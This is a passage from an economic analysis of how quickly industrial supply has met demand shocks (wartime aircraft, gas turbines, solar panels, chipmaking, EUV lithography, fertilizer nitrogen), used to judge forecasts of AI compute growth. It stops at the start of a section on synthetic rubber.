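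In September 1942 Nathan and Kuznets reported that the production goals still exceeded what the economy could supply. Generals objected furiously, but after a two-week dispute they accepted that their goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production", as HistoryNet recounts. The government then began to allocate steel, copper and aluminium centrally. Tanks had been piling up for lack of ships to carry them, and in November the government also cut tank and artillery production to free materials for planes and ships, according to a newspaper report, *U.S. War Production*. This cut partly explains why tank output fell short of its target and why shipbuilding succeeded.

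Much of the growth in US military production during the Second World War came from taking capacity away from civilian goods. The last civilian car left the production line in February 1942, and carmakers went on to build more than half of the country's aircraft engines. Military spending rose from less than 2% of national output in 1939 to 40% in 1944. Gropman argues that there was no production "miracle", because total industrial output rose 45% from 1941 to 1944, compared with 38% in peacetime from 1921 to 1924.

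New factories also added capacity, as spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to almost $8.5 billion in 1942. Ilzetzki found that aircraft plants were typically using new floor space about nine months after the money was spent. That is fast, but the builders had priority for materials and workers. AI companies can outbid other customers for chips and turbines, but they cannot free up materials and workers by ordering car factories to close.

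#### Did pressure make the factories better?

Ilzetzki studied whether high demand itself raises productivity, meaning how much a factory produces from the same labour and equipment. He needed changes in demand that were unrelated to how well a plant was run, because the government gave more orders to plants that were already good at filling them.

Ilzetzki used changes in demand that came from military strategy. The attack on Pearl Harbor led to a surge in demand for bombers, and heavy losses in 1943 showed that bombers needed fighter escorts. For each production line, meaning one model of plane at one plant, he predicted demand from the output of every other line making the same broad type. If the whole country is making more bombers, orders for one bomber line are probably rising for strategic reasons. The monthly records covered 61 plants and 204 lines and included the hours of labour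 that went into the last plane finished each month.

A line that received 1% more demand was making about a third of a percent more planes per hour of labour within a year. If this held for large changes, doubling demand would raise output per hour by about 26% and require only about 59% more hours of work. The gain was larger at plants that had started the war running their equipment hardest. Their output per hour improved by 60% more than that of other plants, and by twice as much when Ilzetzki also counted floor space. He calls this "learning by necessity". Busy plants replaced custom work with standard parts and assembly lines, passed work to subcontractors, and did more to keep workers from missing shifts or quitting.

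The economic historian Alexander Field has a much less favourable view of production in the same war. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he calculates that productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948, after rising about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he blames the sudden change in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and production lines that kept stopping. Most of what workers learned was also specific to products that the country stopped making in 1945.

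A plant can keep learning without becoming more productive overall. Field gives the example of a plant that makes B-24 bombers, with costs falling month by month, and then stops to install new machinery for the larger B-29. Its costs jump, then begin to fall again. Whether the plant is more productive at the end depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth. On average a B-29 cost three times as much, but only the government bought bombers, so there was no market price to show how much of the difference was better quality. Field relies most on his comparison of 1941 with 1948, which avoids much of this problem because both were peacetime years.

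Ilzetzki's method cannot settle the wider question because it compares production lines, so it misses any gain or loss they all shared. His result is the better guide to a factory that makes the same product in growing numbers, such as a standard gas engine. Field's result is a warning for industries that keep changing their products, as AI chip makers do by introducing a new generation every year or two.

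### The gas-plant boom

In June 1998, wholesale electricity in the American Midwest briefly sold for $7,500 per megawatt-hour, compared with a normal price below $50. Recent changes in the law had allowed independent companies to build power plants and sell at market prices, and they saw from the price spike that they could make money. They wanted gas turbines, which were cheap and quick to install. Turbine makers soon sold out several years of production. Buyers paid deposits for places in the production schedule, and some then traded those places.

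Supply responded strongly. Government statistics show that American generating capacity, net of retirements, grew by 10 GW in 1999, 26 GW in 2000, 37 GW in 2001, 57 GW in 2002 and 43 GW in 2003. Nearly all the new plants burned gas. In May 2001 the Bush administration estimated in its energy plan that the country would need about 393 GW of new capacity by 2020. Builders added 151 GW, almost two-fifths of that, by the end of 2004.

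The country as a whole had the electricity it needed, so the argument held. But the extra plants arrived too late for California, which had rolling blackouts in early 2001. Energy traders made that shortage worse by withholding power to raise prices. Construction peaked about four years after the first price spike.

By then companies had built too many plants. From 1998 to 2004 generating capacity grew 24%, while electricity generation grew only 10%. Gas also rose from about $2 per million British thermal units in 1998 to more than $5 in 2003, so the new plants often cost more to run than old coal plants. In 2005 the country's combined-cycle gas plants produced only 35% of their maximum output. NRG Energy and Mirant, two of the largest independent builders, went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine followed in December 2005. The plants stayed in use, and after shale drilling made gas cheap, they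 produced 56% of their maximum output in 2015.

#### Why builders overshoot

Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied the same pattern in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), which covers dry bulk ships from 1976 to 2011. These ships carry cargoes such as coal, iron ore and grain. They take years to build, and anybody with money can order one. When ships were earning a lot, their prices rose and owners ordered many new ones, but buyers at those times earned poor returns.

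Greenwood and Hanson explain this with two mistakes. Owners expect high demand to last longer than it does, and they underestimate how many ships their competitors will order. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose there is enough new cargo for 20 ships, and ten owners notice. Each expects the other nine to order about ten ships in total, so each orders ten more. A hundred ships arrive to carry 20 ships' worth of cargo, even if the owners were right about the cargo. When Greenwood and Hanson fitted their model to the data, fairly small mistakes of this kind were enough to cause very large swings in prices and orders.

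Long delivery times cause much of the oversupply. The Baltic Dry Index, which tracks the cost of shipping dry cargo, fell 94% between May and December 2008, but ships that owners had ordered at the top of the market kept arriving for years. Similarly, a company that ordered gas turbines in 2000 knew that the electricity price was high, but not how many plants its rivals would open in 2003.

### Solar panels and the forecasts that stayed too low

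The utility forecasts of the 1970s were too high every year, while official projections for solar power have been too low. In 2009 the IEA projected that the world would have 244 GW of solar panels in 2030. The world passed that in 2016, 14 years early. Later editions started from the new, higher total and assumed that annual installations would stay roughly level, but they rose steeply.

The world installed about 17 GW of solar panels in 2010, 40 GW in 2014, 100 GW in 2018, 240 GW in 2022 and 600 GW in 2024. Annual installations grew about 29% a year over those 14 years.

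The IEA has replied that its main scenarios only show what would follow from existing government policies and are not forecasts. That fairly describes how it made them, but many people used them as forecasts, and the scenarios missed more than changes in policy. They also missed how much cheaper panels would become as factories made more of them. The price fell from about $2 per watt in 2010 to around 10 cents in 2024, which made panels worth buying in places where governments offered little help.

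The original demand had come from governments, above all Germany's, which guaranteed a high price for solar electricity from 2000. Chinese companies then built most of the factories, with support from local governments. A shortage of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, raised prices in the 2000s, but no single company controlled an essential step, and factories could be built quickly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, puts the usual time to build a new factory in China at 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 months in a hurry. A producer who can build that fast has little need to forecast demand. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more.

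Solar manufacturers also built too much capacity. Panel prices collapsed in 2011, and within two years America's Solyndra, Germany's Q-Cells and the main subsidiary of China's Suntech, then one of the world's largest manufacturers, were insolvent. The excess was larger in 2024, when factories could make more than 1,000 GW of panels a year and customers installed about 600 GW. Installations kept growing both times because new owners or rivals kept the factories running.

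Solar is the best case for the argument that demand creates supply on time, which is usually why people cite it. Panels are small and identical, and a buyer can start using the first one before the last one arrives. Gas turbines have few of these advantages, and transmission lines have none.

### How much faster can factories go?

Solar manufacturers could expand quickly because they kept building new factories. Factories that are already full have much less room to raise output. *Convex Supply Curves* (Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020) measured this across American manufacturing from 1972 to 2011 by comparing how industries responded to higher demand when they had spare capacity and when they were nearly full. To separate changes in demand from changes in supply, the paper used three outside influences on demand: imports by foreign countries, orders from large customer industries, and exchange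 rate movements.

The same rise in demand produced about half as much extra output in industries near full capacity as in industries far below it, and it raised prices six times as much. Near full capacity, each additional 10% of output came with a price rise of 4% to 6%, while in industries with plenty of spare capacity, higher output had almost no effect on prices. The proposed explanation is that a plant has a fixed number of workstations in the short run, and once they are all busy, the owner can only charge more.

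This result and Ilzetzki's finding that the busiest aircraft plants improved the most seem to conflict because the two studies measure different things. Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar looked at how much more an industry produced within about a year, mostly with the plants it already had. Ilzetzki looked at whether managers found better ways to use a plant when they could no longer run it longer. A full factory will probably respond to new orders by raising its price first and its output later.

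Denain and Rivière looked at longer periods and much bigger changes in demand. They compared how fast output of six goods grew before and after a sudden rise in demand, mostly from wars.

| Goods | Growth a year before | Growth a year after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
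| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

They conclude that in the most comparable cases the shock made the yearly growth factor 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. For US fighter production, for example, the factor rose 2.2-fold, from 1.25 to 2.8. The range leaves out rubber, which grew from almost nothing, and drones, whose growth factor rose only 1.2-fold. Even rubber took four years to become an industry, although the government paid for nearly all the plants.

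Multiplying the current growth of AI compute by 1.4 or 2.2 would be a mistake, because AI had its demand shock several years ago and its present growth already includes the response. The useful comparison is between the growth that AI forecasts assume and the growth that other industries achieved after their shocks. The right figure for this comparison is the amount producers add each year, since that is what factories have to make.

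Europe 2031 gives only the total stock of AI capacity and how fast its growth slows. If growth slows smoothly, the world would add about 36 GW in 2026 and about 84 GW in 2028, and yearly additions would change little after that. Ontiveros and colleagues make a bolder forecast for American data centres alone.

| Yearly output or additions | Start | End | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military planes, 1940–43 | 6,028 | 85,433 | 2.4-fold |
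| US generating capacity, 1999–2002 | 10 GW | 57 GW | 1.8-fold |
| Solar panels worldwide, 2010–24 | 17 GW | 600 GW | 1.3-fold |
| *Forecast:* AI capacity worldwide, 2026–28 | 36 GW | 84 GW | 1.5-fold |
| *Forecast:* US data centres, 2026–30 | 21 GW | 84 GW | 1.4-fold |

The growth rates in the AI forecasts are well within what factories have managed before, but only solar kept up its pace for more than a few years. Growth in aircraft output slowed from 2.5-fold in 1942 to 1.8-fold in 1943 and 1.1-fold in 1944, as the factories that were easy to convert ran out and the military stopped needing more.

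The absolute amounts are harder to match. The 84 GW of new American data centres forecast for 2030 is about one and a half times the generating capacity the country added in 2002, its best year in that boom. Existing plants could supply some of the power, but sites that generate their own need extra capacity. The 2002 record also came four years after the price spike that started the boom, and turbine makers had not yet been through the crash that followed.

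Denain and Rivière's own forecast for robots shows how a shortage of one part can hold back a factory that is otherwise ready. Humanoid robots need high-precision reducers, sets of gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and the world makes enough of them for only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think makers could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were strong enough, because the gears don't require a clean room and need to be accurate only to micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while advanced chips need accuracy a thousand times finer.

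## Whether money could hurry a hard technical step: chipmaking

Makers of planes, turbines and solar panels mostly had to produce more of something that already worked. Chipmakers must do that too, but every few years they also need a machine or process that nobody has yet made to work. Money pays for buildings, parts and staff, so it should help a company make more copies of a known machine, but it is less clear what money can do when engineers don't know how to solve the problem.

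### The industry's roadmap

Starting in 1992, the chip industry wrote down its technical targets. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, set targets for the following 15 years, and more than 800 people worked on it. They marked in red each target that nobody knew how to meet in manufacturing, and warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002) defined these "red bricks" both as requirements with no known solution and as things that need billions of dollars of research. The second definition assumes that the spending will produce a solution.

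For a long time the roadmap was too cautious. The 1999 edition forecast chips with 130-nanometre features in 2002 and 100-nanometre ones in 2005. The industry reached 130 nanometres in 2001, and the new edition moved 100 nanometres up to 2003, according to Semiconductor Digest. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, told students that the pace should now slow down, but acknowledged that a slowdown had been predicted before.

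The table compares the 2001 targets for ordinary desktop processors with what Intel sold. Density is the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, per square centimetre. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second.

| Year | Density planned (millions per cm²) | Density of an Intel desktop chip | Clock speed planned (GHz) | Clock speed of a leading Intel desktop chip |
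|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 138 | 112 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 276 | 383 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 2010 | 552 | 490 | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| 2013 | 1,104 | 790 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| 2016 | 2,209 | 1,300 | 28.8 | 4.0 |

Transistor density stayed fairly close to the plan. Intel was about 40% below it by 2016, but that is a delay of only a little over two years at the planned pace of doubling every three years. Other companies did better. The processor in Apple's 2016 iPhone had about 2,640 million transistors per square centimetre.

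Clock speeds barely rose after 2004. Even IBM's mainframe processors, the fastest on sale, ran at only about 5 GHz in the 2010s. Yet the forecast had already allowed for a slowdown. Kahng explained that clock speeds used to double with each generation of chips because smaller transistors switched about 1.4 times as fast and designers split the work into shorter steps, which gave another factor of 1.4. By 2002 the steps were almost as short as they could usefully be.

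Heat then slowed the growth in clock speed. A faster clock uses more power, and designers had limited this by lowering the voltage with each generation. Around 2004 they could not lower it much further without making the transistors leak current. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 that October. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* recounts that later editions of the roadmap cut the expected growth in clock speed to about 8% a year and then, in 2011, to about 4%.

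The clock-speed forecast failed even though demand was strong. Buyers had paid for faster processors for decades, and Intel was one of the richest manufacturers in the world. Chipmakers ended up putting several processors on each chip, which helps only when software can divide up its work.

Other forecasters had copied the figures by then. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes a chart of clock speeds that climbs until 2016. Its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, cites the roadmap for every figure from 2001 onwards, and the chart plots these figures as a continuation of real measurements.

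### Twelve years late: extreme-ultraviolet light

Chip density kept rising even though the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that were supposed to make this possible did not arrive. Factories print chip patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. In 2001 the best factories were moving to ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Kahng listed EUV as one of the options for 2007. For 2010 and later, his table listed only EUV and other methods that had never been used in volume production.

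EUV light is hard to make, and most of it is lost inside the machine. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light, which leaves less than 3% after ten mirrors, so the source has to be very bright. ASML's machines fire a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a glowing plasma.

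ASML wanted its machines to process 125 wafers an hour for volume production, which took about 250 watts of EUV light. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips.) In 2012 the machines at customers' sites produced about 10 watts and processed fewer than ten wafers an hour. They could print fine patterns, but too slowly for a factory to make money with them.

In 2012 ASML's three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, paid to speed up its development of new machines. They bought 23% of the company for €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research over five years. Intel hoped to bring the machines forward by as much as two years. ASML passed the money for the shares on to its other shareholders, so only the €1.38 billion went to research. That still averaged €276 million a year, nearly half of what ASML spent on research in 2012.

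ASML then bought Cymer, the San Diego company that made the light source, and reached 250 watts in 2017. Samsung and TSMC were using EUV in volume by 2019, 12 years after the roadmap's first date and seven after the investment. Patel puts the time from a working machine to mass production at five to seven years. EUV might have come even later without the money, and there is no comparable company to check this against. But the customers did not get the speed they had hoped for. Intel, which paid the most, was the last of the three to use EUV in volume, in 2023.

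In the meantime chipmakers kept using 193-nanometre light, whose last entry in Kahng's table was for 2004. They put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Later they began printing each fine layer in several passes, for example every second line first and then the lines between. In 2018 TSMC was using these methods to make chips with about 8,300 million transistors per square centimetre, nearly four times the roadmap's target for 2016.

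Repeated exposures cost more and leave more chances for error, because each pass has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometres. Intel relied on them for chips it had first planned for about 2016 but could not make in volume until 2019. TSMC's customers got their denser chips anyway. Under the scoring rule, EUV came late, but the forecast of denser chips held because repeated exposures substituted for EUV.

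### The larger wafer

The same 2012 investment was also meant to help develop wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300. The larger wafer would have had 2.25 times the area, so a factory could have made more than twice as many chips from each one. Intel set aside about €550 million of its research money for 450-millimetre machines and about €275 million for EUV.

ITRS had expected the industry to need 450-millimetre wafers in 2013. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC aimed to have trial production lines in 2012, and in 2011 they joined IBM and GlobalFoundries in a research consortium in Albany, New York. ASML paused its work on the larger wafer in November 2013 because its customers were no longer sure when they wanted it. The consortium wound down around the end of 2016, and no factory has made chips for sale on 450-millimetre wafers.

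Nothing about the 450-millimetre wafer was as hard as making EUV light, but the companies that had to pay for most of the new equipment had little to gain from it. Equipment makers had spent heavily on the move to 300 millimetres around 2000 and waited years to earn the money back. Only a handful of chipmakers were large enough to fill a 450-millimetre factory, and each would have needed fewer machines than before. The gain was also smallest in lithography, the most expensive step. A lithography machine exposes a wafer one small rectangle at a time, so a wafer with 2.25 times the area takes more than twice as long.

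The forecast for the larger wafer failed because its backers abandoned the wafer. Chip buyers lost much less, since factories could add capacity with more 300-millimetre lines.

### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

The chip shortage that began in 2020 was mainly a shortage of production capacity. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the first months of the pandemic, and by the time car sales recovered, makers of laptops and games consoles had taken that capacity. Most chips in a car come from older production lines that chipmakers had long known how to run. By late 2021 those lines were working at more than 90% of capacity, and the US Department of Commerce found that the typical buyer of scarce chips had less than five days of stock, down from 40 days in 2019.

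Executives who could see the order books disagreed about when it would end.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu: TSMC would meet carmakers' minimum needs by the end of June | Carmakers were still cutting production for lack of chips in 2023 |
| July 2021 | Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger: one to two more years | Roughly right for the industry as a whole |
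| September 2021 | AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su: easier in the second half of 2022 | Right for computer and graphics chips, which were plentiful by then |
| April 2022 | Gelsinger: until 2024 | Worldwide chip sales fell by 8% in 2023 |

Liu's forecast was about TSMC's own deliveries, and he warned that a chip took seven or eight months to pass through the supply chain into a car. A car needs hundreds of chips from many suppliers, and one missing part can stop the production line. Carmakers would have paid ten times the price for a chip that cost a few dollars. But chipmakers had little reason to build new factories for old, cheap products, and the carmakers' parts suppliers usually bought the chips.

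By the time Gelsinger moved his forecast for the end of the chip shortage to 2024, demand for phones and computers was about to drop, and customers were holding chips they had ordered in a panic. The memory makers suffered most. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year, and SK Hynix, its South Korean rival, cut its investment by more than half. A memory factory takes years to build, so those cuts were still limiting supply when AI companies tried to buy memory in 2026.

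The shortage of computer and graphics chips ended within about two years, close to the better forecasts. The shortage of car chips lasted about two years longer than Liu had forecast, a long delay for a product that manufacturers already knew how to make.

### TSMC in Arizona

In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix, Arizona. It would make 20,000 wafers a month using what was then its most advanced process, starting in 2024. The US government wanted the factory badly and later awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in subsidies.

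In July 2023 TSMC delayed the factory's opening to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. In the end, volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, with a share of working chips similar to that of TSMC's factories in Taiwan. That met the original 2024 date, but a factory that opened so late in the year can have supplied very little of the capacity planned for 2024. The factory took four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production, about as long as Edelman and Ho allow for a new leading-edge factory.

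The process was already four years old, and TSMC had refined it in Taiwan. That probably helped, because the Arizona staff were copying a working factory. A more advanced second factory planned for the site has slipped more. TSMC announced it in December 2022 and scheduled it for 2026, then 13 months later delayed it to 2027 or 2028.

### Wafers and memory in 2026

AI companies ran short of chips in 2026, after earlier shortages of chip packaging and power. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) trace the shortage mainly to TSMC's N3 (3-nanometre) process, which nearly every leading AI chip moved to at about the same time. They estimate that AI products will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

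The supply that other customers could give up looked large across all advanced logic, but it is small for N3, the process that the newest AI chips need. If AI took every N3 wafer in 2027, it would gain only about 16%.

Phones are the main remaining source of N3 wafers for AI chips. TSMC's customers planned to use about 437,000 of these wafers for phones in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of them, about 109,000, would make 700,000 of Nvidia's newest AI chips, called Rubin. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers, so 109,000 would be enough for about 2 GW, a tenth of what SemiAnalysis expects American data centres to add in 2026.

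TSMC cannot quickly add capacity because its clean rooms are full, and it must build new ones before it can install more machines. The AI boom started in late 2022, but the company's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues expect the shortage to last about two years from March 2026.

Memory is just as scarce. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which needs three to four times as many wafers per unit of storage as ordinary memory. If sales of phones, computers and other consumer goods fell by a quarter, that would free ordinary memory equal in capacity to almost 80% of the high-bandwidth memory that buyers wanted in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. But the same wafers would make only a quarter to a third as much high-bandwidth memory, enough to meet about 20% to 27% of that demand.

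Ordinary memory is now so scarce that its profits are close to those on high-bandwidth memory, or even higher, so memory makers have less reason to switch to the high-bandwidth kind. Micron expected to meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from some key customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the largest designers' spending on AI chip components by late 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

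Packaging recovered much faster. In late 2024 and early 2025, it was the main limit on AI chips, and the four largest designers were using nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC then expanded, and the shortage eased during 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chief executive said in early 2025 that capacity had quadrupled in under two years. Packaging is simpler than making the chips, and other companies can do some of it.

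### A ceiling of 200 gigawatts

Patel expects lithography machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029 and estimates that they will cap AI chip production at about 200 GW a year by 2030. His calculation has four steps.

1. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes.
2. The gigawatt also needs about 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of memory. They bring the total to about 2 million passes, which implies an average of about five passes for each of these wafers.
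3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Over a year that is 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 591,000 passes. Dividing 2 million by this gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, and Patel rounds it to 3.5.
4. The industry has 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML will add about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, so there will be about 700 by the end of the decade. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 GW.

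The arithmetic is sound, but several of the inputs could change a good deal.

ASML has already raised its plans. ASML (2026) expects to be able to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and in July it was studying another 30% increase for 2028. That increase would bring output to about 110 machines a year, two years before Patel expected it to reach 100. If output stayed at 110, there would be about 755 machines at the end of 2030 instead of 700. This would raise the ceiling only to about 216 GW, because ASML will have built most of the machines in use in 2030 in earlier years. Shipping a machine in pieces and reassembling it also takes many months, so machines delivered in 2030 will add little before 2031.

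Faster machines would make a bigger difference. Patel ignored improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple. ASML has shown a 1,000-watt light source, up from 600 watts, and told Reuters that a machine could process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, compared with 220 now (Evertiq, 2026). *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) gives an eventual range of 400 to 500. These are the manufacturer's ratings, while Patel's 75 is an estimate of what factories actually achieve. If actual speeds rose in the same proportion as the rating for 2030, the ceiling would rise by half. That would require every machine in use by then to have the new source, which seems unlikely.

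Phones, computers and ordinary servers will also need EUV machines, but Patel assumes in the calculation that AI gets all of them. Enverus, an energy data company, estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of all EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% in 2030. Its main forecast for 2030 is only 25 GW of AI chips, which looks too low because American data centres are adding almost as much in 2026. AI's growing share of N3 also suggests that it will use more than 30% of EUV passes.

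| Assumption for 2030 | AI chips a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's sum: 700 machines, all working for AI | 200 GW |
| Machines delivered in 2030 do not count yet | 171 GW |
| ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 | 216 GW |
| Every machine is 50% faster | 300 GW |
| AI gets half of the output | 100 GW |
| AI gets 30% of the output | 60 GW |

One plausible set of assumptions is 110 machines a year from 2028, no contribution from those delivered in 2030, a 50% speed gain on half of the remaining machines, and half of all output going to AI. That gives about 115 GW a year. Europe 2031's forecast needs about 84 GW a year from 2028, so it fits, though without much room. SemiAnalysis's figure for American data centres alone in 2030 is equally large, which would leave about 31 GW for the rest of the world.

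The ceiling limits computing less than it limits gigawatts, because at the present rate of improvement a gigawatt of chips made in 2030 will do about 3.2 times as much computing as one made in 2026. However, future chips may need more EUV passes per gigawatt. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, for example, will carry about four times as much high-bandwidth memory as Rubin.

A newer EUV machine, High NA, can print finer lines in a single pass and could remove some of the repeated exposures. Intel planned in 2022 to use it in production from 2025. By July 2026 it was using the machine in volume for particular layers of some of its laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). That delay of about a year was far shorter than the original EUV machine's, but High NA kept the same kind of light source, and its main novelty was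 larger optics.

Factories could also go back to older processes that don't need EUV. Patel thinks this would help less than it seems, because a large AI model runs on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, but at only about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. With weaker chips, the model has to be split into more pieces, and the chips spend more time waiting for data. Patel compares two generations of Nvidia chips made on similar processes. The newer one performs about 20 times better when serving large models at a fairly high speed, although it has only two or three times the raw calculating power.

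### Why suppliers hold back

ASML had a working machine in 2019, and making more should be easier than inventing the first, yet it will make only 65 in 2026. A shortage of cash hardly explains this. Patel puts the cost of three and a half machines at $1.2 billion and the cost of the gigawatt of AI capacity they support at about $50 billion, so ASML could double its prices and add little more than 2% to the buyer's total cost. Instead, it has raised prices only as much as the machines have improved, and most of the profit from the AI boom goes to companies further along the supply chain.

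Much of the delay comes from ASML's suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each machine, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on them. New staff take a long time to learn the job. More than 10,000 suppliers contribute to the machine, and each has to decide whether to expand.

They are deciding with very poor information, because chip companies sit far from the final customer and double-ordering inflates the demand they see. The analyst Stacy Rasgon told Tom's Hardware that their real visibility into demand is "precisely zero". Patel describes a chain in which each company builds a little less than its customers ask for. If an AI company wants 100 more units of capacity, and the chip designer, the chip factory, ASML and Zeiss each plan for 10% less than the company before them, Zeiss prepares for about 66.

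The industry is cautious because demand has fallen short before. In November 2022 ASML told investors that it would be able to make 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. Memory makers then cut their spending. In October 2024 ASML lowered its forecast for 2025, partly because customers wanted their EUV machines later than planned (ASML, 2024). It had taken only €1.4 billion of EUV orders in the quarter just ended. Suppliers that had prepared for 90 machines a year would have been left with unused capacity.

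Two years later, in October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the output planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The company was looking for ways to expand capacity by more than the 30% it had been considering for 2028, and it had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

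Customers are now taking on some of the risk. ASML (2026) reported in April that chipmakers are expanding faster because they have long-term agreements with their own buyers, and that some want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. If those orders are firm, Zeiss and the smaller suppliers can hire people now for machines that factories will need in three years. If customers can cancel the orders, the suppliers would be in about the same position as in 2022.

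## Whether another material or method filled the gap

A forecast can still come true when an input stays scarce if a substitute fills the gap. When EUV machines were late, for example, chipmakers made up for the delay with repeated exposures. People remember these successes better than the failed attempts, so substitution looks more reliable than it is. How long a substitute takes depends largely on how far engineers had developed it before the shortage began.

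### Nitrogen from the air

In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the wheat-eating countries would run out of land. He set out the calculation in his *Address of the President before the British Association*, a yearly meeting of British scientists.

1. About 516 million people lived on wheat, up from 371 million in 1871.
2. Farmers could add at most 100 million acres to the 163 million they already used. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, that would feed the growing population only until 1931.
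3. After that, yields would have to rise. Field trials in England showed that 23 pounds of sodium nitrate, a nitrogen fertilizer, produced one more bushel. Raising the world average to 20 bushels would therefore take 12 million extra tons a year.
4. The only large source was a strip of desert in Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons a year. On a generous estimate it held 50 million tons, or about four years' supply at the new rate.

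Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat cannot use it until it is fixed, or combined with other elements. Crookes knew of no process that did this cheaply. He suggested burning nitrogen in an electric arc, which he had demonstrated in 1892, and estimated that power from Niagara Falls would bring the cost to £5 a ton, against £7 10s for Chilean nitrate. He also thought Niagara could power production of the whole 12 million tons without losing much of its flow. By his own figure of 14,000 kilowatt-hours a ton, this would have taken about 19 GW year-round, more than three times what the entire river could generate between Lake Erie and Lake Ontario.

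Norwegian engineers built arc plants beside cheap hydropower from 1905, but a different process became the main one. Fritz Haber, a chemist in Karlsruhe, combined nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia, and in 1908 he offered the method to the German company BASF. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), Carl Bosch, who led the work at BASF, described what it took to turn Haber's apparatus into a factory.

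BASF first needed cheap hydrogen, which it learned to make from coal and steam. It also needed a new catalyst to speed up the reaction, because Haber's best one was osmium, and the world had only a few kilograms of it. Bosch's team ran 24 test rigs day and night for years and made about 20,000 tests, which led them to iron mixed with small amounts of other substances.

The steel vessel was an even harder problem. The first two tubes burst after 80 hours, because hydrogen had soaked into the steel and removed the carbon that made it strong. Bosch solved this with a thin lining of soft steel to keep the gas in and a thick outer jacket to hold the pressure. Small holes through the jacket let out any hydrogen that seeped past the lining. The first converter of this kind dates from March 1911.

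BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913, and a year later it was making 40 tons a day, according to the German patent office, DPMA. That was less than 1% of the nitrogen the world used annually by the late 1920s. The First World War then cut Germany off from Chile's nitrogen, which it needed for explosives as well as crops, so the government expanded synthetic production at great expense. In 1928, thirty years after Crookes spoke, the world produced 1.66 million tons of nitrogen, about 53% of it from the air and 24% from Chile, according to the Southland Times (1929), a New Zealand newspaper.

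Substitution therefore maintained the nitrogen supply. The wheat supply also kept up with demand, but mostly because farmers planted more land. Canada, whose prospects Crookes thought were exaggerated, had about 25 million acres of wheat by 1930. American yields were still around 15 bushels an acre, about the same as in 1898, so most American wheat farmers were not yet using the new fertilizer. In 1931 the world had so much unsold wheat that its price collapsed.

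### Synthetic rubber

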